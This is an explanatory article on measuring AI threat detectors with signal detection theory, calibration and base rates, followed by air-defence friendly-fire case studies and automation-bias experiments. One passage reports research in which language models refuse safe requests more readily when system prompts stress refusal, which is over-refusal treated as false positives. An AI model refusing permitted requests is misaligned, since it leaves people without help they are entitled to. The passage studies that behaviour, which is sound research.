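# False positives and calibration when general AI models are specialized to identify threats

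## How to measure a threat detector: discrimination, threshold, base rate and confidence

A threat detector is a person, device or program that examines items one at a time and marks some as dangerous. Developers can build one by fine-tuning a general AI model, which has learned from broad collections of text or images. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples from one domain, so that it can identify enemy vehicles, cyberattacks or dangerous software flaws. The fine-tuned model usually scores better on a test of the task, but it isn't necessarily a better detector. The score may have risen because the model distinguishes threats from harmless things more reliably. It may also have risen because the model flags items more readily and the test contains a much higher proportion of threats than the real world does. Telling these explanations apart requires measurements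 beyond the test score.

### Two distributions and a threshold

Threat detectors can be measured with signal detection theory, which grew out of radar. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a radar operator on the south coast of Britain in the Second World War. Enemy aircraft produced some of the dots on the operator's screen, and weather or other clutter produced the rest. The dots often looked alike, and the operator had to decide whether to alert the nearest air base. An alarm for a real raid was a hit, and fighters might meet the bombers before they reached land. No alarm during a real raid was a miss, and the bombers might catch the defenders' planes on the ground. An alarm for clutter was a false positive, which wasted scarce fuel and wore out crews and machines. No alarm when there was no raid was a correct rejection, and everyone could rest.

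In the 1950s, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed a general theory of this problem (Acoustics Today, 2021). *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. Psychologists soon applied the same mathematics to human perception.

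The theory assumes that the evidence that an item is a threat can be expressed as a single number. For the radar operator, this number might reflect how bright and steady a dot was. For a language model that must answer "threat" or "harmless", it can be the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for "threat" to its probability for "harmless". Threats have higher numbers on average, but their range overlaps with that of harmless items. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with the pressure inside the eye. In their example, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor can only choose a threshold, say 30, and treat every reading at or above it as a sign of disease.

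A lower threshold catches more of the diseased eyes and, because the distributions overlap, more of the healthy ones too. A higher threshold spares the healthy eyes and misses more disease. So a detector needs two numbers to describe it. The standard version of the theory takes both distributions to be bell curves of equal width and computes the two numbers from the hit rate, which is the share of real threats that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that it flags:

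d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold measured from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the detector requires strong evidence to flag a threat and negative when it requires little.

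Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example in which an observer gets 60 trials with a signal and 60 without, and scores 47 hits and 21 false positives. The rates are 78% and 35%, so d′ = 1.17, and the formula above gives c = −0.20, a slight lean towards "yes". (Landy reports c as 0.385 because he measures it from the centre of the noise curve, but this describes the same decisions.) When a test produces no misses or no false positives, z is infinite, and a common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four cells of the table. A detector that catches five threats out of five is then counted as catching 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Tests of rare threats often rely on counts about that small, so a d′ from such a test should be given a wide margin of error.

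The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. It also comes from radar; *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* traces such plots to wartime efforts to tell true objects from false "blips". The threshold in use corresponds to one point on the curve. Discrimination is how far the whole curve bows towards the corner where every threat raises an alarm and nothing else does. It is summarized by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen threat yields stronger evidence than a randomly chosen harmless item. The area is 0.5 for guessing, about 0.92 for a d′ of 2, and 1 for perfect discrimination.

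Mammography shows why the distinction matters. Swets and colleagues describe a strict threshold that finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, and a lenient one that finds 95% and wrongly flags 50%. The formulas give d′ = 1.68 for the strict threshold and 1.64 for the lenient one, so discrimination is the same to within rounding, while c falls from 0 to −0.82. The lenient threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 30 more of every 100 healthy women. That may well be worthwhile, but someone who looked only at the cancers found would mistake it for better discrimination.

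Better discrimination can raise the hit rate without adding false positives, which a shift of threshold alone cannot do. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of diagnostic features and a computed probability of cancer for each case. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-positive rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have used the improvement to lower the false-positive rate, or to improve both rates by smaller amounts.

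In a later experiment from the same group of studies, the computed aid raised the area by only 0.02 across all 146 cases. On the 56 hardest cases, the unaided radiologists were near guessing, at 0.60, and the aid lifted them to 0.72. Discrimination therefore depends on the test items as well as the detector. A model that cannot tell a tank from a tractor under a tarpaulin will still get a high d′ on a test full of empty fields and obvious tanks. Harmless items that closely resemble a threat, such as the tractor, are called hard negatives. A d′ from a test without them is a poor guide to performance in places that have many.

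### Where the threshold belongs

The best threshold depends on how common threats are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an item yields evidence x. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is P(harmless | x) × C(false positive). Letting it pass is a mistake only if it is a threat, at an expected cost of P(threat | x) × C(miss). Each C counts the whole difference between the wrong decision and the right one. The detector should flag the item whenever flagging is the cheaper course, that is, whenever

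P(threat | x) / P(harmless | x) > C(false positive) / C(miss)

Bayes' rule splits the left-hand side into two factors. One is the likelihood ratio L(x), which says how many times more often a threat yields this evidence than a harmless item does. The other is the odds of a threat before anyone looks, p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate, the share of all examined items that are real threats. Moving the odds to the other side gives the rule

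flag if L(x) > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C(false positive) / C(miss)]

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. On the ROC plot, β is the slope of the curve at the best operating point. With two equal bell curves, and x measured from the midpoint between them, the logarithm of L(x) is simply d′ times x, so the best criterion is

c = ln β / d′

If misses and false positives are equally bad, the best threshold is the one that makes the fewest mistakes, and it depends on how common threats are. For a fairly good detector, with d′ = 2, that threshold has β = 1 and c = 0 when half of all items are threats. The detector then catches 84% of threats and wrongly flags 16% of harmless items. If only 1% of items are threats, β is 99 and c rises to about 2.3. The false-positive rate drops to 0.05%, but the hit rate drops to about 10%. The detector's d′ is the same in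 both cases, so the lower hit rate comes entirely from the change in threshold.

The table follows such detectors through 10,000 items, each at the best threshold for its circumstances.

| Discrimination | Base rate | Costs | Best c | Threats caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | 50% | equal | 0 | 4,207 of 5,000 | 793 |
| d′ = 2 | 1% | equal | 2.30 | 10 of 100 | 5 |
| d′ = 2 | 1% | a miss costs 10 times as much | 1.15 | 44 of 100 | 158 |
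| d′ = 2 | 1% | a miss costs 99 times as much | 0 | 84 of 100 | 1,571 |
| d′ = 2 | 1% | a false positive costs 10 times as much | 3.45 | fewer than 1 of 100 | almost none |
| d′ = 3 | 1% | equal | 1.53 | 49 of 100 | 12 |
| d′ = 4 | 1% | equal | 1.15 | 80 of 100 | 8 |

If misses and false alarms are treated as equally bad and the base rate is 1%, the detector with d′ = 2 makes about 95 mistakes in 10,000 cases. A detector that never raised an alarm would make 100. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is almost the same for both, which makes it a nearly worthless measure for rare threats.

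A detector for rare threats may still need a lenient threshold if missing one would do enough harm. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Bombs are very rare, which favors a strict threshold, but missing one is a catastrophe and a needless search is only an annoyance. In the formula, ln β is the sum of the logarithm of the odds and the logarithm of the cost ratio, so a miss that is 99 times as harmful as a false positive exactly cancels a base rate of 1%. This helps only where false positives do little harm. If the alarm leads to a missile launch and the harmless item is an airliner, there may be no threshold at which a detector with d′ = 2 is of much use. Better discrimination also helps, as the last two rows of the table show. A detector with d′ = 4 catches 80 of the 100 threats with 8 false positives, whereas the detector with d′ = 2 produces 1,571 false positives to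 catch 84.

Landy reports that when experimenters make signals rare or penalize one kind of mistake more heavily, people typically move their threshold in the right direction but not as far as the formula recommends. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told language models what share of the texts they were shown came from an AI and measured how much this shifted their answers. Base models, which have had only their initial training, shifted their log-odds by less than the change in the stated share warranted, and most models with further training shifted theirs by more. Telling a model that threats are rare evidently does not guarantee that it will act accordingly.

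### How many alarms are real

Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real threats, matters more than the hit rate to the reviewer, who sees the detector's alarms and must accept or reject them. Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as much as on the detector.

Suppose a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% examines 10,000 items. If half of them are threats, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 threats and 250 of the 5,000 harmless items, so about 95% of its alarms are real. If 1% are threats, it flags 90 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless items, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. If one item in a thousand is a threat, the share of real alarms drops below 2%. The detector's d′ is 2.9 and its threshold is the same in all three cases.

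Developers often want a test set with as many threats as harmless items, because a test with only ten threats measures very little. This is fine as long as people use the results for the hit rate and the false-positive rate, and don't rely on the 95%. But confusing these figures is common, even among people with training. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard example of breast screening, in which 1% of the women screened have cancer and the test finds 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. About 7% of the women who test positive have the disease. Physicians asked for this number have given the hit rate, or the hit rate minus some other figure.

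Psychologists call the mistake base-rate neglect, and a detector can make it worse. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart using an AI aid. One version of the aid was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed version made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the aid, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The participants were laypeople and the patients fictitious, so the study is weak evidence about trained analysts. But it suggests that a person reviewing a detector's output will not automatically correct for the detector's failure to account for how rare threats are.

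### Confidence

Many detectors attach a probability to each verdict, and a reviewer may lean on it heavily. A model is calibrated if those probabilities match the facts: of all the items to which it gives 80%, about 80% turn out to be threats. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

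ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

For a detector that states the probability of a threat, "share right" means the share of the bin that really were threats. The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless item:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (probability − outcome)²

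Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score also reflects how well the probabilities separate the two kinds of item, which ECE does not. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that a model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell threats from harmless items. If 1% of items are threats, a model that gives every item a 1% probability of being a threat has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent, but its d′ is 0. A second model that gives every threat 65% and every harmless item 55% discriminates perfectly, and a threshold of 60% would catch every threat with no false positives. Yet its ECE is 0.55 and its Brier score is 0.30, both far worse than the first model's. Remapping 65% to 100% and 55% to 0% would fix the second model's calibration, but no remapping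 could make the first model discriminate, because it gives every item the same answer.

Real measurements are harder to interpret. Cacioli put trivia questions to small language models and treated the probability each model gave its own answer as evidence that the answer was right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lower ECE, 0.089 against 0.112 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, while Mistral had the higher discrimination, 1.97 against 1.39, on a relative of d′ that allows the two bell curves to differ in width. These results don't justify Cacioli's conclusion that Mistral needs only an adjusted criterion and no more capability. Cacioli warns that Mistral's 1.97 is unstable and probably nearer 1.5, and Llama has the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.77 to 0.71. The study does establish that the two bell curves differ in width, as they did in all 42 conditions. When the widths differ, a d′ computed from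 a single pair of rates can change slightly even if only the threshold has moved, so a careful evaluator measures several points along the ROC curve.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the detector whose alarms were 95% real on a balanced test assigns each alarm a 95% probability of being real. It is calibrated on that test. Where 1% of items are threats, only 15% of its alarms are real, but it still assigns each one 95% unless somebody corrects its probabilities for the new base rate. Its confidence is then 80 percentage points too high, even though the model hasn't changed.

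### What fine-tuning can change

A neural network's behaviour is determined by its weights, the numbers it uses in the multiplications and additions that turn an input into an answer. A large model has billions of them. Fine-tuning starts with the weights from general training and adjusts them on a smaller set of examples so that the desired answers become more probable. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers must be trained. It leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them, stored as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of about 16.8 million weights, a rank 8 correction needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The developer can keep this adapter in a small separate file and attach or remove it as needed. A small adapter can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because the correction applies to every input the model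 processes while it is attached.

The change may be in discrimination, as the developer hopes, but whether it is an improvement depends on the task. Laubrock compared six base models with their further-trained versions on telling human from AI-written German texts, and found that further training had lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. On another task, judging whether negated statements are true, it improved the poor answers of several base models. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states did well on both tasks, so the information was largely there already, and training had changed how the models turned it into answers.

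Laubrock then tested specialization more directly by adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. This improved the models' judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed their judgments of chat messages, so that they rated human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. A test on newspapers alone would have shown only the gain. Authorship is not a threat, and we can't assume the effect would be the same size for tanks or malware. But a single test score cannot reveal that a model has improved on material like its training set and become worse than guessing on some other material.

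Fine-tuning may instead move the threshold, which shifts easily in language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated 13 models as detectors of dangerous requests, counting a refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and a refusal of a safe one as a false positive. They changed only the standing instructions that precede each request. Every model refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusal than when they stressed answering; on average, the threshold c fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Discrimination differed greatly between models but changed much less, and less consistently, with the instructions. More explicit instructions also produced more refusals without reliably improving discrimination. The three commercial models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open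 models.

Training can do the same thing more permanently. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models choose to act, for instance by calling a software tool. Two of their models had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate), at 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, whether or not it was needed. The researchers then found a direction in a model's internal activity that made it more likely to act, shifted the activity in that direction, and trained the original model to imitate the shifted version. In four models this moved the criterion with no significant change in discrimination. Accuracy rose in models that had started out too cautious and fell in those that had started out too eager. Training on correct answers raised discrimination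 but also moved the criterion. This makes a fine-tuned detector hard to evaluate, because a single score can combine a real improvement with a change of threshold.

Fine-tuning can change a model's stated confidence without changing any of its verdicts. Suppose it doubles all of the model's log-odds, as training that keeps rewarding more probability on already correct answers might roughly do. An item at 50% stays at 50%, and the order of the items does not change. With the threshold at 50%, the same items raise the alarm, so the hit rate, the false-positive rate and d′ stay the same. But an alarm that used to come with 88% confidence now comes with 98%, and a reviewer who sends back everything under 95% for a second look would no longer send it back.

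## Air defences that fired on friendly and civilian aircraft

Air-defence equipment tracks objects in the sky and labels some as hostile. The crew must then decide whether to fire, and may have only a minute to check the label. Several times since 1988, a crew has fired on an airliner or a friendly jet, and official investigators have reconstructed what the equipment measured and what the crew believed. The equipment followed rules that engineers had written, so these cases are not evidence about fine-tuning itself. They are still relevant because a fine-tuned detector would also face rare threats, broken sources of information and reviewers under pressure.

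### What a reply proves, and what silence proves

Military forces identify aircraft mainly through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship, aircraft or ground station sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the other aircraft sends back a coded reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists five modes of IFF, which can work alone or in parallel. Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code and Mode 4 an encrypted one. Civil air traffic controllers use the same technique to track airliners.

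IFF is a form of cooperative identification, which requires the target to take part, while non-cooperative identification does not. *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999) describes non-cooperative systems that build a signature from an object's sound, heat and radio emissions and compare it with a library of known signatures. An image model that recognizes tanks does a similar job. Non-cooperative identification is harder when friends and enemies have the same hardware. In *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment expected this problem to become more common after the Cold War.

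A correct coded reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Suppose 1,000 aircraft are in the air and 10 of them are enemies, none of which can give the right reply. If the transponders on 2% of the 990 friendly aircraft have failed, about 20 friendly aircraft are silent too, and they make up about two thirds of all the silent aircraft. Silence therefore raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile from 1% to about a third, which is still too low to be a good reason to launch a missile.

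Now suppose the fault is in the device that sends the question. Then none of the 990 friends reply, and the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is back to 1%. Asking again doesn't help in either case, because a broken device will probably stay broken. And a neutral airliner has no military code to send.

For these reasons the Office of Technology Assessment proposed using cooperative systems to sort targets into friends and unknowns, then non-cooperative systems to look for enemies among the unknowns. The office expected most people with a weapon to hesitate before firing on a target only because it had not answered an identification query.

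### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had just taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian military jets. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official American inquiry.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. Aegis recorded its own data, so Fogarty's team could compare its measurements with the crew's reports. The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed, with its transponder replying with a civilian code, but crew members in the ship's combat information centre told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them and picking up speed.

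The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a misread IFF reply. An operator reported a response in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contain no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty attributed this to the operator leaving the interrogator set to the range of the airfield while the Airbus flew on, so that a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas replied instead. The supposed descent is harder to explain. Aegis displayed altitude as a number on a small readout that didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier numbers and compare them. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude.

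The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the Independence Day weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a gunfight. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back. In the formula for the best threshold, the warnings raise the expected base rate and the memory of the Stark raises the harm assigned to a miss, and both changes lower β. If the harm assigned to each kind of error stays the same, a captain who puts the chance of an attack at 50% instead of 1% will fire on evidence 99 times weaker.

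Lowering the criterion in this way can be rational, but a low criterion alone doesn't explain why the crew read a climb as a descent. Fogarty's report used the term "scenario fulfillment" for how crew members, once they believed the aircraft was an F-14, unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. Expectation therefore affected the decision twice, first by reducing how much evidence the crew required and then by changing how they read the evidence.

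Review also failed to prevent the mistake. Someone in the room suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark. He had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat. The airliner didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it couldn't receive, so the crew again took silence as a sign of hostility.

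The sensor data therefore distinguished threats from harmless aircraft well, but the information that reached the captain did so poorly. The inquiry found that he had acted prudently on what he was told. It could not establish how much the display, as opposed to stress and expectation, contributed to the false reports that the aircraft was descending, because the people who made them had sincerely believed them.

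### Weapons that outrange identification

Friendly fire caused 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Garamone puts friendly fire's share of all US casualties, both killed and injured, at about 17%.

Neither figure is a false-positive rate. If friendly fire kills 30 soldiers and the enemy kills 100, the share of deaths from friendly fire is 23%. If the enemy kills 1,000, the share is 3%, even though the soldiers identified their targets equally well in both cases. The 1991 share looked high partly because total losses were low and partly because earlier shares had been underestimated. Military writers often quoted 2%, but medical records from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam showed 12% or more wherever good data existed.

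Misidentification is also only one of several causes of friendly fire. The US Army sorted 58 direct-fire incidents from those three wars by cause and attributed 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentified targets and 19% to inexperience, with the rest unknown. A perfect identification aid would have directly addressed about a quarter of them.

Friend and foe are harder to tell apart at long range. Major Bill McKean, who managed a US programme to test identification equipment, told Garamone that American weapons could kill from farther away than their users could tell friend from foe. The evidence improves as a target comes closer, so a soldier who fires at maximum range decides while d′ is still low. If threats and friends are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, 31% of decisions are wrong at a d′ of 1 and 16% at a d′ of 2. The soldier could wait for better evidence, but that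 may let an enemy come close enough to shoot.

McKean said the Pentagon had studied stricter firing rules and found that rules tight enough to reduce friendly fire let the enemy inflict more casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment drew the same trade-off as a curve in which total losses first fall and then rise as precautions become stricter. It added that in many Gulf War incidents the shooter had been in no immediate danger and could have taken longer before firing. An army that can see and shoot farther than its enemy has some time to identify targets, though slower fighting might have prevented the coalition from encircling the Iraqi forces.

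### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in that war, not aircraft, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The batteries mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

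Far more is public about the Tornado. It was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot crew's radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew interrogated the contact by IFF, got no reply and fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry concluded that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

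The software classified a missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they had to fit the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria amount to a low threshold, and much of the breadth in this case had no benefit because it covered weapons that the crew had little reason to expect.

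The test's other condition was the lack of an IFF reply, which two separate faults produced. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not show up in the cockpit. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew its IFF had failed. Mode 1 might have been a backup, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, which may be why it didn't have the codes. Without that gear, the battery's crew also lacked the wider picture of friendly air traffic.

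The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Register (2004) reported a description of the American troops as inexperienced, but the Board called the crew fully trained and criticized the content of their training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognizing generic threats but had little practice with false alarms.

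The Defense Science Board also found that the Patriot system as a whole was largely automatic and that operators were taught to trust its software. That design was meant for heavy missile attacks, but in the 30 days of this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1.

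When friendly aircraft outnumber real targets 4,000 to 1, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of friendly aircraft produces four false targets for every real one. The table applies several false-positive rates to the actual numbers, assuming the detector catches all nine missiles.

| False-positive rate per sortie | Friendly aircraft flagged | Enemy missiles flagged | Share of targets that are real |
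|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.005% | 2 | 9 | 82% |

The last row matches what happened in the war. Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, yet nearly one in five of the objects they are known to have engaged was a friendly jet. If we treat the war as a test and add half a case to each cell, these figures give a d′ of about 5.5, which would be very high for a laboratory test.

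That number makes the system look more accurate than it was, because most of the 41,000 sorties looked nothing like a missile attack on a Patriot battery, and many may never have come near one. The hard negatives were the few jets that descended towards a battery without a working transponder, and nobody has published their number. The two losses also leave out false alarms that didn't bring down an aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions another US fighter that a Patriot mistakenly tracked, and whose pilot bombed the radar in response. Crews may also have rejected other false alarms in time. On the other hand, the Defense Science Board pointed out that with some 60 batteries operating, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error on each occasion could be expected to kill someone.

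The base rate was even lower for anti-radiation missiles. All nine successful or probably successful engagements in the board's public summary were against ballistic missiles. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm for one was false, however good the software was.

The threshold was too low for the number of friendly aircraft in the sky, and there were no IFF replies to identify the Tornado as friendly. The crew's review did little to catch the error because they had one minute and had been taught to trust the system's label. The Board of Inquiry listed these as contributory factors but did not determine how much each contributed, and the transponder's power failure remains an inference.

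The F/A-18 case is less settled. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't explain why the jet looked like a ballistic missile or what the Patriot crew did before firing. The board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that data often failed to pass between Patriot and other air-defence systems.

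It recommended fixing both problems, marking out safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators had better information than the software's label and enough time to use it. Experiments on people's reliance on identification aids suggest that neither better information nor more time is enough by itself. The existing arrangement had also worked well against its intended targets. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would probably have had little effect on that performance, since they concerned a different kind of weapon.

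### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Aegis was involved in another error in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane's length or two behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, adds that the ship targeted a third jet but did not fire.

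Gettysburg's crew mistook the jet they shot down for one of several anti-ship cruise missiles that Yemen's Houthi forces had fired at the group that night, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF had intermittent faults, and its connection to Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

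The people on watch didn't know that the IFF had failed. When the fault is in the interrogating system, the ship gets no reply from a friendly jet, just as it would get none from a missile, so the lack of a reply should have counted for nothing. The crew gave it the weight it would have had if the equipment worked, which is a failure of calibration. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was not confined to the cruiser, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

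A second mistaken belief made this worse. Air Force Times reports that observers on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, anything still flying towards the carrier would very likely have been hostile. The crew were right that real attacks were common, and a fairly low threshold made sense in those waters, as the Houthis had tried to engage Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. But the crew underestimated how many friendly aircraft were still flying.

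Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, 2025). They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision strongly enough, and too little joint training. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

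Others had information that might have helped. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that a supposed cruise missile had turned into blue tracks, the colour for friendly aircraft. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible for the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet, but the delay suggests that the system for catching errors worked no better than the one for identifying aircraft.

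Several levels of review therefore failed, and the jets were misidentified because the ship had lost the evidence needed to tell friendly aircraft from missiles. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions, and press accounts do not establish whether the software or a person first labelled the jets as missiles. The answer affects the remedy, because better software would not have corrected a label that a person entered by hand.

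### The 2026 Iran war

CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The cause was under investigation when CENTCOM announced the incident, and no official findings have been published.

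Even the type of weapon is uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible, rather than the ground-based missile battery that "air defences" suggests. In that case, a pilot may have made the mistake, using different sensors and rules from a Patriot crew's. There is no basis yet for blaming discrimination, the threshold or review.

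Three friendly jets went down in one episode, and Gettysburg had targeted three in one night. A false-positive rate is an average, so it can hide clusters of errors. If errors were independent, each with a one in 20,000 chance, three in a row would almost never happen. But when the first error has a shared cause, such as a broken interrogator or a wrong belief about who is flying, the next one becomes much more likely.

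On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM, in a preliminary assessment, called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches, so the other pilot too may have been expecting an attack. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before its pilot ejected, and the full investigation is still open.

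## Experiments with people who use identification aids

Experimenters show people many scenes, give some of them an identification aid that is wrong a fixed share of the time, and count the mistakes. They can then compare decisions made with different aids or with none. Investigators of a real shoot-down can't make that comparison, because they can reconstruct what the crew saw and did but can't rerun the event. Most participants in the experiments are students and none are under fire, so the error rates may not carry over to combat. The differences between conditions are more informative, because they show how an aid changes people's decisions.

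Researchers call relying too much on an aid misuse, and relying too little on it disuse. Automation bias is a tendency towards misuse, in which a person accepts a machine's output without properly weighing the other evidence.

### Misuse and disuse

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked them to decide whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The misuse rate was 0.27 and the disuse rate was 0.13. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of reliability.

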